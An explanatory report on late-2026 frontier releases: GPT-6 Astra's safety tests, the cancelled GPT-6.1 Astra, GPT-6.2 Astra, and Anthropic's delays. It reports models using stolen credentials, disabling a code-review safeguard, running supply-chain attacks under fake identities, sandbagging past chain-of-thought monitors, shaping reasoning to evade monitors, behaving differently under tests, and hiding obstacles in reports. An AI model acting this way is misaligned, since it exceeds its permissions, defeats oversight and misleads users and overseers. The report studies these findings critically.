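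The card gives examples of serious flags. Asked by a user to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Asked by another user for an emergency change, it altered a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code and tried to publish the change anyway. In both cases the model was trying to finish the task. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for passwords and other credentials.

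This result is harder to trust because Astra may behave better when it suspects a test. Its reasoning showed signs of that suspicion in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained why Astra had fewer serious flags than Sol, OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had written down such a suspicion. Astra still had about 57% fewer. That is good evidence that the suspicions the models wrote down don't explain the gap, but it can't rule out an effect from suspicions that Astra never wrote down.

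The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's bad behaviour. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer, and monitors check it for signs of bad intentions. Astra's chains of thought are often shorter than Sol's and contain less of the evidence a monitor needs. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes there. In passages of about a thousand tokens, it followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

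Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. UK AISI estimated that Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems at a difficulty level of 30.9 minutes this way, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

This matters for the flag counts because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulation by judging the chain of thought. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models took 80 seriously wrong actions, and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's and 42.5% of Astra's. It would flag 72 actions for Sol and 34 for Astra, less than half as many, even though both models misbehaved equally often.

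Detection is unlikely to drop this much for the most destructive actions, because an action like deleting a database leaves evidence outside the model's reasoning. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, a specialised monitor that could see everything the model did missed almost nothing. Quiet misbehaviour is a bigger problem, especially sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, though it had caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag secretly.

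OpenAI had instructed Astra to hide its underperformance, so the test measured its ability to do so and gave no evidence of a tendency to. However, Kovacs (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, that the model had later quietly underperformed on safety research tasks in practice and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it.

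Before the launch, Apollo Research had concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. In one simulation, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, and Apollo had only three days for its tests. OpenAI published Apollo's conclusion in the card but left it out of the overview.

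### UK AISI's simulated attacks

OpenAI and UK AISI both tested whether Astra would attack something outside its assigned task, and they got very different results.

OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face break-in. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym exercises and planted an easier target nearby, which a model could attack to get an answer without solving the exercise. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately. In another test, a simulated message board urged models to misbehave. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

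UK AISI designed its test around other incidents, in which models had attacked real open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack, because malicious code in one project can reach every product built on it. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) says the institute asked Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation. In the scenario, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every website, tool and person, so Astra couldn't harm anyone. UK AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber filters to see what Astra would attempt without them.

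In UK AISI simulations, Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though UK AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5. Astra typically used fake identities to submit malicious code to outside projects. It often asked for permission first, but the only reply it got was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as a yes, even after noting that no human had written it.

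The summary in the system card, which OpenAI published at launch, gives a lower figure of 60 in 499 runs, or 12%. It covers runs in which the instructions didn't mention whether the model could use the internet, and it appears to count a range of malicious actions, including supply-chain attacks. The 29.2% comes from the results UK AISI published on 28 September and counts only full attacks. Full attacks couldn't be more common than malicious actions of all kinds in the same set of runs, so the two figures must come from different runs or different scoring rules.

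In both publications, clearer instructions greatly reduced the misbehaviour but didn't stop it entirely. In the card's version, Astra misbehaved in 2 of 500 runs once the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. In the later results, UK AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack and told the model more plainly that anything not listed was off limits. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. That remaining rate is much higher than the card's, at least partly because UK AISI had picked the worst scenarios.

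UK AISI's main caveat was that Astra often considered whether the scenario was simulated, and was sometimes right about specific flaws in it. If the model attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look worse than it is as well as better, so critics who use it to dismiss OpenAI's good results should give this bad one less weight too. The bad result still counts for something, because UK AISI noted that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they attacked.

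OpenAI wrote in the overview that Astra was better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". That was true in OpenAI's tests, but in UK AISI's simulations Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to carry out a full attack. OpenAI left the UK AISI test out of the overview but summarised it frankly in the card. The card gave no figure for Sol, so readers couldn't learn until 28 September that the older model had done better.

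### The arguments over the release

OpenAI based its case for release mainly on Astra's alignment. It acknowledged in the card that Astra was substantially harder to monitor, but argued that monitoring is a second layer of protection and no substitute for a model that behaves well. In its tests, Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol, which made the company "confident in still deploying" it. OpenAI had built several of those tests after Astra's training ended, so the model couldn't have learned them. In one of these later tests, Sol tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

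OpenAI also pointed to its other safeguards. It had retrospectively tested the protections already on its public products in July and believed they would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and Astra's protections were stronger. It wanted defenders to have the model as well.

Transformer's report on the same card described "a worrying picture" of a model that had dangerous hacking abilities and that researchers couldn't understand or confidently control. It raised the possibility that Astra was pretending to behave well to pass OpenAI's tests. Nothing in the card shows that it was, but a model that pretended successfully would produce much the same results as one that behaved well. Telling the difference had also become harder, because Astra's chain of thought was less readable and the model was more likely to notice when it was being tested.

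This weakens OpenAI's argument more than the company acknowledged. It accepted less reliable monitoring because the alignment tests looked good, but it had scored some of those tests by reading the model's reasoning, so the good results depend partly on that same monitoring. Sol is also a low standard, because it took part in the Hugging Face break-in. As Anthropic had argued about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model can misbehave less often and still do more damage.

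The decision to release Astra is easier to defend for misuse than for misalignment. OpenAI had measured Astra's hacking ability in detail, admitted that it was dangerous and withheld the most powerful functions from most users. OpenAI had much less outside evidence about how the model itself would behave. Apollo had three days to test it, and UK AISI, which also reported limited time, couldn't finish testing how easily people could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent. OpenAI had already delayed the model for weeks to improve its security, and a few more weeks of outside testing might have answered some of these questions before the public got access.

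OpenAI promised in the card that it wouldn't accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It didn't state the limit, although it was only weeks away from deciding whether to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

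## GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: one cancelled, the next released

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it wouldn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model had behaved in safety tests. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a fault similar to one of those that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI published a full system card for GPT-6.2 Astra but only a few remarks about GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't easily tell why it released one and not the other.

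### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model did only what it had permission to do, and the other tested whether it accurately reported its actions. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

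Jain also said that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want persistence, because an agent that stops at every obstacle needs constant attention. But if an agent has to update a database and its password doesn't work, it could try again, look for a documented alternative, or use a colleague's password that it found in a file. Using the colleague's password might finish the job, but nobody gave the agent permission to do it.

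A more persistent model can break more rules even if its judgement is no worse. Suppose that each time an agent tries to get around an obstacle, it has a 30% chance of succeeding and a 2% chance of exceeding its permissions, regardless of earlier attempts. An agent that gives up after one attempt finishes 30% of its tasks and oversteps in 2% of them. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds, up to ten times, finishes about 97% (1 − 0.7^10) but oversteps at least once in about 6%. A company that counted only finished tasks would see the improvement but miss the increase in overstepping.

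Making the agent give up sooner would reduce the overstepping but lose most of the benefit. It would be better to make each attempt safer, so that the agent tries every permitted method and then asks for help. That is harder to teach, because training often rewards the finished result, and the grading may not take into account how the model reached it.

An agent that exceeds its task is more dangerous if it also reports its work inaccurately. If an agent uses a password it shouldn't have, the user can change the password and check the database, but has no reason to unless the agent reports what it did. Jackson (2026) wrote in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that GPT-6.1 Astra's greater tendencies to deceive and to exceed its task were a potentially dangerous combination.

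### What OpenAI published about the cancelled model

Jain told the public that the model had got worse in two respects, but not by how much. OpenAI gave no scores when it announced the decision, and it didn't say what score would have met "the bar". Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said OpenAI also hadn't explained what it meant by staying within scope. He was one of the academics quoted the next day in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. The centre is a British organisation that collects scientists' comments for journalists.

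OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a system card for GPT-6.1 Astra since then, and its promise to report on deployments doesn't clearly require one.

OpenAI did publish safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model with the same version number, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October. The addendum has sections on whether the model respects warnings, leaves a planted target alone during difficult hacking exercises, and avoids deceiving users. OpenAI could have published a similar short document about GPT-6.1 Astra, since it had already run at least the two evaluations that Jain mentioned.

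The failing scores would have been especially useful, because a passing score alone shows readers only that it was good enough. With one model's failing score and another's passing score on the same test, readers would know that OpenAI's limit probably lay between the two. Companies have some reason to keep such results private, because details about an unreleased model could help competitors, but the rate at which a model misreports its work reveals little about how to build it.

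### Delayed or scrapped

News outlets described the decision differently. The Associated Press wrote that OpenAI was "delaying" the model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had cancelled the launch, while *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited the New York Times and said OpenAI had "scrapped" it.

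"Cancelled" is the better word for what happened to the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI later released smaller models numbered 6.1, but the next Astra was GPT-6.2. Rojas (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

Jackson reported that OpenAI would still use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults that had stopped the release. A base model is the product of the first, very expensive stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Later training shapes how it behaves with users and carries out tasks. OpenAI therefore kept much of the work that had gone into the cancelled release.

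It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra uses the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra. If it does, OpenAI spent seven weeks repairing the cancelled model and released the result under a new number, so "delayed" would be partly accurate. Staff can also keep training and testing a model after its release is cancelled, so the risk inside the company remains. OpenAI's agents had already attacked outside organisations during tests, so Jackson objected that the public now had to take the company's word that its further work would be safe.

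### The obstacles GPT-6.2 Astra left out

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra together with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It made both available to developers and to paying and education users of ChatGPT Work and Codex. According to OpenAI figures relayed by Rojas, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

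OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out the same day. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted its risk ratings in a review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, the category for models that could speed up AI research. No model OpenAI had previously released had reached that level. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting this, but doubted that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most.

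GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that both new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. OpenAI calls this "blocker deception" and gave it its own page in the card.

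A report that leaves out an obstacle can mislead a user even if everything in it is true. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a company's sales in three regions, but the file for one region is missing. The model could summarise the other two accurately and present the summary as complete. The user might then make a decision for the whole company without knowing that one region was left out.

The New Stack, a technology news site, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests. Owen (2026) repeated the report in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* and pointed out that the headline didn't say what OpenAI had compared the model with. It was probably GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI used for comparison throughout its summary of the card.

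A doubling also means little without the underlying rates. Suppose 20 of 100 programming tasks run into an obstacle. If the old model hides one obstacle in ten and the new model hides two in ten, the old model gives 82 reports that mention no problem, 2 of them wrong, and the new model gives 84, 4 of them wrong. About 95% of the new model's clean reports are still accurate. If the rates are instead four in ten and eight in ten, the new model gives 96 clean reports, 16 of them wrong, and a careful user would have to check everything.

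OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions. But developers who build their own products on the model write their own instructions and may not know they need similar ones. Instructions also don't change the model's underlying tendency to leave things out.

### Weaker resistance to jailbreaks and to monitoring

Both GPT-6.2 models also resisted jailbreaks less well at first. OpenAI noticed the decline before release and changed which high-risk requests the models refuse. According to Mowshowitz, this only partly fixed the problem. A model that refuses a wider range of requests isn't necessarily better at recognising disguised ones.

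The results on evaluation awareness and monitoring make the good alignment scores harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

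Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and testers see it misbehave in 1% of all runs. If it recognises the test in 10% of runs, it misbehaves in about 1.1% of the others. If it recognises the test in 40% of runs, it misbehaves in about 1.7% of the others. Two models could therefore have the same score even though one misbehaves about 50% more often when it doesn't recognise the test. These numbers are invented, and real models don't always behave better when they suspect a test, as UK AISI's simulated attacks with GPT-6 Astra showed.

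OpenAI hadn't said in September how much further decline in monitoring it would accept, so readers in November had no earlier limit to judge GPT-6.2 Astra against. Mowshowitz thought monitors that could see both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

OpenAI was more open about these problems than it had been with GPT-6 Astra. This time, the safety summary at the start of the card included the model's main faults: evaluation awareness, the evasion of monitors, the omitted obstacles and the decline in jailbreak resistance.

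Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported related complaints from early users, who had seen the models get stuck in unproductive loops, give confusing answers and declare tasks complete too early. OpenAI believed that some of these reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but acknowledged that it still had work to do on the experience of using the models. That explanation may well be right. If so, it is important to know whether the safety tests covered the final version, since a late change that makes a model more pleasant to use can also affect how it behaves.

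Ten days after the launch, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solved extremely hard problems but struggled to tell what the user wanted. It seemed very good at producing work that an AI grader would score highly, whether or not the work matched the user's intention. Mowshowitz called it "pretty misaligned" and found most of the feedback negative. Such impressions are less systematic than OpenAI's tests, and unhappy users may be more likely to comment. But they come from ordinary work, which gives the model fewer cues that it may be under evaluation.

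### What separated the no from the yes

The public evidence about the two models overlaps on only a few points.

| | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | OpenAI cancelled the planned October release | OpenAI released it on 17 November |
| Staying within its permission | Worse than its predecessor | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, with fewer improper actions in simulated office work |
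| Reporting on its own work | Worse than its predecessor | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Not announced | Weaker at first, then partly repaired |
| Main public evidence | Remarks by the head of safety systems | A full system card |

The clearest difference is that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more likely to exceed its permissions, while GPT-6.2 Astra apparently hadn't. Perhaps OpenAI would accept less complete reports from a model that mostly stayed within its permissions, but not from one that also exceeded them. That would be sensible, because leaving an action out of a report does more harm when the model should never have taken it.

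But both models had become worse at reporting on their own work. In the Science Media Centre's collection, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, defined accurate reporting as telling the user what a model did, including any actions it couldn't complete. By that definition, GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions are the same kind of fault that had contributed to GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation. OpenAI hadn't published its own definition in September, so it may have been measuring something more serious, such as reports of work the model hadn't done.

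Other explanations also fit the evidence. The decline may have been larger in GPT-6.1 Astra than in GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said it had given the GPT-6.2 models its strongest safeguards yet, so it might have accepted behaviour in November that it would have rejected in September. Commercial pressure may also have grown, since GPT-6.2 Astra offered better results at a much lower price and the company had already cancelled one flagship.

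OpenAI hasn't published enough for an outsider to choose between these explanations. An outsider would need at least both models' scores on the same tests and the level at which OpenAI would refuse a release. It would also help to know whether the "bar" is fixed or moves with each model. If OpenAI only checks whether a new model is about as good as the last one, several small declines could add up to a large one without any release failing the comparison. GPT-6 Astra was also a doubtful standard because it carried out attacks in UK AISI's simulations. Jackson quoted Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, as saying that the model attacked even targets it had said were real.

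### Whether a company should decide alone

Jackson thought OpenAI had probably made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra and deserved credit for it, but found it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one deciding. This was partly because OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models during development, and seemingly didn't tell officials for weeks after its agents got into Australian government medical data.

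Jackson argued more broadly that any developer faces commercial pressure to release its models, because a company earns more when it has the best model on the market. Some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI kept resisting the pressure, its competitors might see a chance to get ahead. Jackson wanted regulations that would let governments assess models and decide whether they were safe enough to release.

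The academics whose comments the Science Media Centre published mostly agreed that voluntary decisions weren't enough. Barez called it "great news" that companies were willing to stop a release, but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how they make such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI for health at the University of Sheffield, called the decision one small step and asked for enforceable, government-led rules. Newman-Griffis also said that the more companies talked about slowing down, the less changed.

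Baronchelli said it was odd to debate whether OpenAI should have held back the model, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is right that companies have a duty not to release unsafe products, but it makes the decision sound too easy. Any brake can fail, so carmakers and regulators have to settle how reliable brakes must be and how to test them. There is no comparable agreed standard for AI agents, and Baronchelli acknowledged that the available information didn't show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm.

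Baronchelli raised another problem, which would affect official testers as well as the company. Research on groups of AI agents has found that testing each agent alone can't always predict how they will behave together, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. A regulator could test one copy of a model and approve it without discovering how hundreds of copies would behave together.

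One reply to Jackson is that the developer knows its model best. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and they had access to its training, internal records and earlier versions. A government office with a few weeks and a small budget might have missed the problem. The US government's role in the GPT-5.6 release also gives little reason to think officials would explain themselves better, since CAISI published no results and nobody published a standard.

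That is a strong argument for keeping developers involved, but a weaker one for giving them the final decision. Knowing a model well doesn't remove the temptation to release it, and a company can share what it knows with people who have no stake in the launch. Barez warned of a different danger, that companies might work with outside evaluators in a way that let them shape regulation for their own benefit.

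Another reply is that the system worked, because OpenAI did hold the model back. The decision hurt the company, since it came the day before its annual developer conference. The week before, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models, and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had more safeguards. Some people were bound to suspect a publicity stunt, Jackson wrote, but investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The announcement also came a day before AI executives met President Trump, when looking responsible had some value, but cancelling a flagship model was a lot to give up for that.

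The cancellation shows that OpenAI's process can stop a model, but one case can't show how often it stops the models it should. To judge that, outsiders would also need to know about the close decisions that ended in a release, which may include the decision on GPT-6.2 Astra.

A reader who commented under Jackson's article offered a blunter defence, saying that only OpenAI can decide not to release a model because OpenAI made it. But Jackson wasn't proposing that a government should force a company to release anything. A regulator with the power to refuse a release would still let a company cancel its own model, so GPT-6.1 Astra would have stayed off the market either way. The disagreement is about models that a company wants to release, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, the day before it launched that model, so work under those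 agreements can hardly have influenced the decision.

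## Anthropic's delays of November 2026 and how they were reported

On Monday 30 November 2026, two months after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had also been holding back models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was mostly about the laws he wanted Congress to pass, but it also covered three separate decisions: one about releasing models, one about using a model inside the company and one about training the next model. Many journalists reported only one of these decisions or treated them as one, so the public got conflicting accounts of what Anthropic had delayed and for how long.

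### Three decisions in one essay

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, filters like those around Claude Fable 5, weren't good enough. Amodei said the filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

The company had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting staff use while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Amodei didn't say how long this restriction had lasted or whether it was over. An earlier restriction, in February, had kept Claude Mythos Preview out of staff programming tools for 24 hours.

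The remaining decision concerned pretraining, the first stage of training, which produces a base model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the paragraph about it on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January because it had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment, and better security against theft of their parameters, than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

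| Decision | Reason | Length | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the general release of new frontier models | The misuse filters weren't good enough for more capable models | Not stated | Better filters |
| Limit staff use of one frontier model | Anthropic wanted more tests and stronger monitoring and controls | Not stated | Not stated, but presumably the end of that work |
| Delay pretraining of the next model | Anthropic wanted better security and alignment | At least six weeks | Anthropic must be satisfied with its progress by January, or it will extend the delay |

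The release pause affected models that customers might otherwise have received soon, while the training delay affected a model that didn't exist yet. If pretraining took three months and later training and testing took two more (both figures are invented), a model begun in mid-November would be ready in mid-April, and one begun in early January in early June. The training delay could therefore postpone a release by several weeks, but that release was months away. Neither decision took existing models off the market. Rojas (2026) told readers this about the training delay in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

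### Which delay lasted six weeks

The most serious mistake was in Johnson's article for CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, which applied the length of the training delay to the release pause. The article quoted Amodei accurately on both the release pause and the limits on staff use. But according to Johnson, Anthropic's researchers had six more weeks to strengthen the safeguards on its latest model, and might take longer if they weren't satisfied by January. A reader would have concluded that a finished model was likely to reach the public in January, though Amodei had given no date for its release.

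*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, described the training delay correctly. It explained that pretraining is the initial stage of training and reported that Anthropic might extend the delay. But it didn't mention the release pause, so its readers had no reason to think that any model close to launch was late. The phrase "latest AI model" could also have misled readers into thinking it meant the Claude model they were already using.

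Axios dropped a detail about Anthropic's release decisions when it updated its story during the day. The morning version, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), described the training delay correctly and mentioned "pausing model launches" in a single clause. The afternoon version, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), added material about an essay by OpenAI's leaders but omitted that clause.

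Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was slowing the release of its next model and, in the next sentence, that it had pushed back training by at least six weeks. Describing a training delay as a slower release is defensible, since a model that starts training later will probably come out later. But a reader could easily have thought that Anthropic had a model ready and was keeping it back. That was apparently true of other models, which the article didn't mention.

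The CNN story *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), which Scripps carried on its local news sites, led with the release pause. Its summary said that Anthropic was pausing general release so that safety and security could keep up with development. That matches the essay, although Amodei gave a more specific reason, which was that the filters weren't good enough. People who saw only the headline and summary wouldn't have learned that Anthropic had also delayed training.

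Shorter reports could confuse readers even more. News Radio 920 AM & 104.7 FM's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model To Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reported a six-week delay to the company's "next AI model", which could mean a delay to either its training or its release. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), a plain-English summary of a Bloomberg report, said that Anthropic had "put off releasing" the model and advised businesses to plan for a later release. Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) was one of the most accurate short accounts of the release pause, and included the condition that Anthropic first develop better systems for flagging harmful use.

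Amodei was partly responsible for the confusion. He described the release pause and the training delay in separate passages of an essay more than 4,000 words long, and he gave a duration only for the training delay. A reporter working quickly could easily have applied that figure to the wrong decision. A table of the three decisions at the top of the essay would probably have prevented most of the mistakes.

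### What Amodei left out

When Amodei announced the release pause, he didn't name the models, say how many there were, or say whether they included the one with restricted staff use. He gave no test results for the filters and didn't explain what standard they had to meet. OpenAI had disclosed little about GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had at least named the model and described the two evaluations on which it did worse.

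Without results, readers can't tell whether the filters had got worse or the models had become more dangerous. A filter that misses one harmful request in a hundred may be good enough for a model that gives attackers a little help, but not for one that can run an attack by itself. For a more dangerous model, Anthropic would need a better filter even though the old one worked as well as before. But if attackers had found new ways past the filters, the models already on sale might also be at risk, which customers would want to know.

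Anthropic had been more specific about an earlier pause. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Axios (2026) added in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual job. In November, the condition was that Anthropic be satisfied with its progress.

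The public learned of that summer pause late. In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If the pause began soon after the July incidents, it was probably under way or had just ended when Anthropic said this. Amodei revealed the November delay only on the last day of the month when training was due to start. A company that announces its own delays can choose when to do so and may never mention others.

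### The jump in the share price

Investors seemed untroubled. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November after a record public offering that raised $81 billion. On the day of the essay, they opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. That was their first close above $100 and 28% above the offering price of $83, which Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, a comparison of news coverage, also reported.

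The delay may still have cost Anthropic something, because nobody can separate its effect on one day's share price from other effects. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and prices of newly listed companies can move a lot for many reasons. Nolan reported that industry insiders had been passing on rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some investors may have bought shares because of the rumours. Others may have been pleased that the company could keep selling its current models while it improved security.

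### Restraint, lobbying or publicity

The essay can be read as a report of restraint that set Anthropic back against its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival and the rival kept working, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead. METR had also recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so each lost week meant more lost progress.

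The staffing changes support this reading. According to Nolan, Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley cited the transfers as evidence that this was more than a delay. Transfers are harder to fake than a postponement because employees know whether they have changed jobs.

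But Anthropic may have given up less than it appears. Archimedes, another commenter, asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of their training anyway. Amodei didn't say what the company would do with the computing power. OpenAI had also delayed training of its most powerful models in September, so Anthropic wasn't losing six weeks to a rival that had trained without interruption all autumn. The delay was also voluntary, since version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped the commitment to pause. That makes it better evidence of restraint than a compulsory delay would be, but it also means Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

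Amodei's own words are strong evidence that he was positioning Anthropic for legislation. He presented the company's actions as "a demonstration of our belief" in the five principles he wanted Congress to adopt, which included a power to block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards hadn't kept up with their abilities. Democrats had just won a majority in the House, and their leader had called AI regulation a top priority. The new Congress would first meet in January, about when the six weeks ended, and one commenter on LessWrong found the timing suspicious.

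Anthropic's earlier lobbying gives people a reason to be sceptical. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from the company was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. In the essay, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but called even the safety standards Anthropic wanted its rivals to copy "woefully inadequate".

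Amodei also proposed that the law require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. He said Anthropic would try waiting 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposed. The difference is reasonable because a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, while a legal requirement would slow them too. But the 14-day trial can't show much about how a three-month wait would work.

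Anthropic did have reason to want good publicity. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on AI systems that build more capable successors. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. An announcement that put safety first gave the company a useful response to both the protesters and the coalition.

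Publicity is also part of Amodei's stated strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He wants other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices because employees and customers reward them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. A delay that nobody heard about couldn't influence competitors in this way, so Amodei's publicity isn't evidence that the delay was fake.

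The three readings are compatible, and the evidence supports a real delay that Anthropic also used for political and commercial purposes. It is uncertain how much Anthropic gave up. The day before the essay, CA23 (2026) argued in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company planned to race ahead, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expected that lead to be less than a month by the time Anthropic paused. If so, a later pause of six weeks would leave Anthropic behind any rival that kept going, and Anthropic would be under much more pressure to cut it short.

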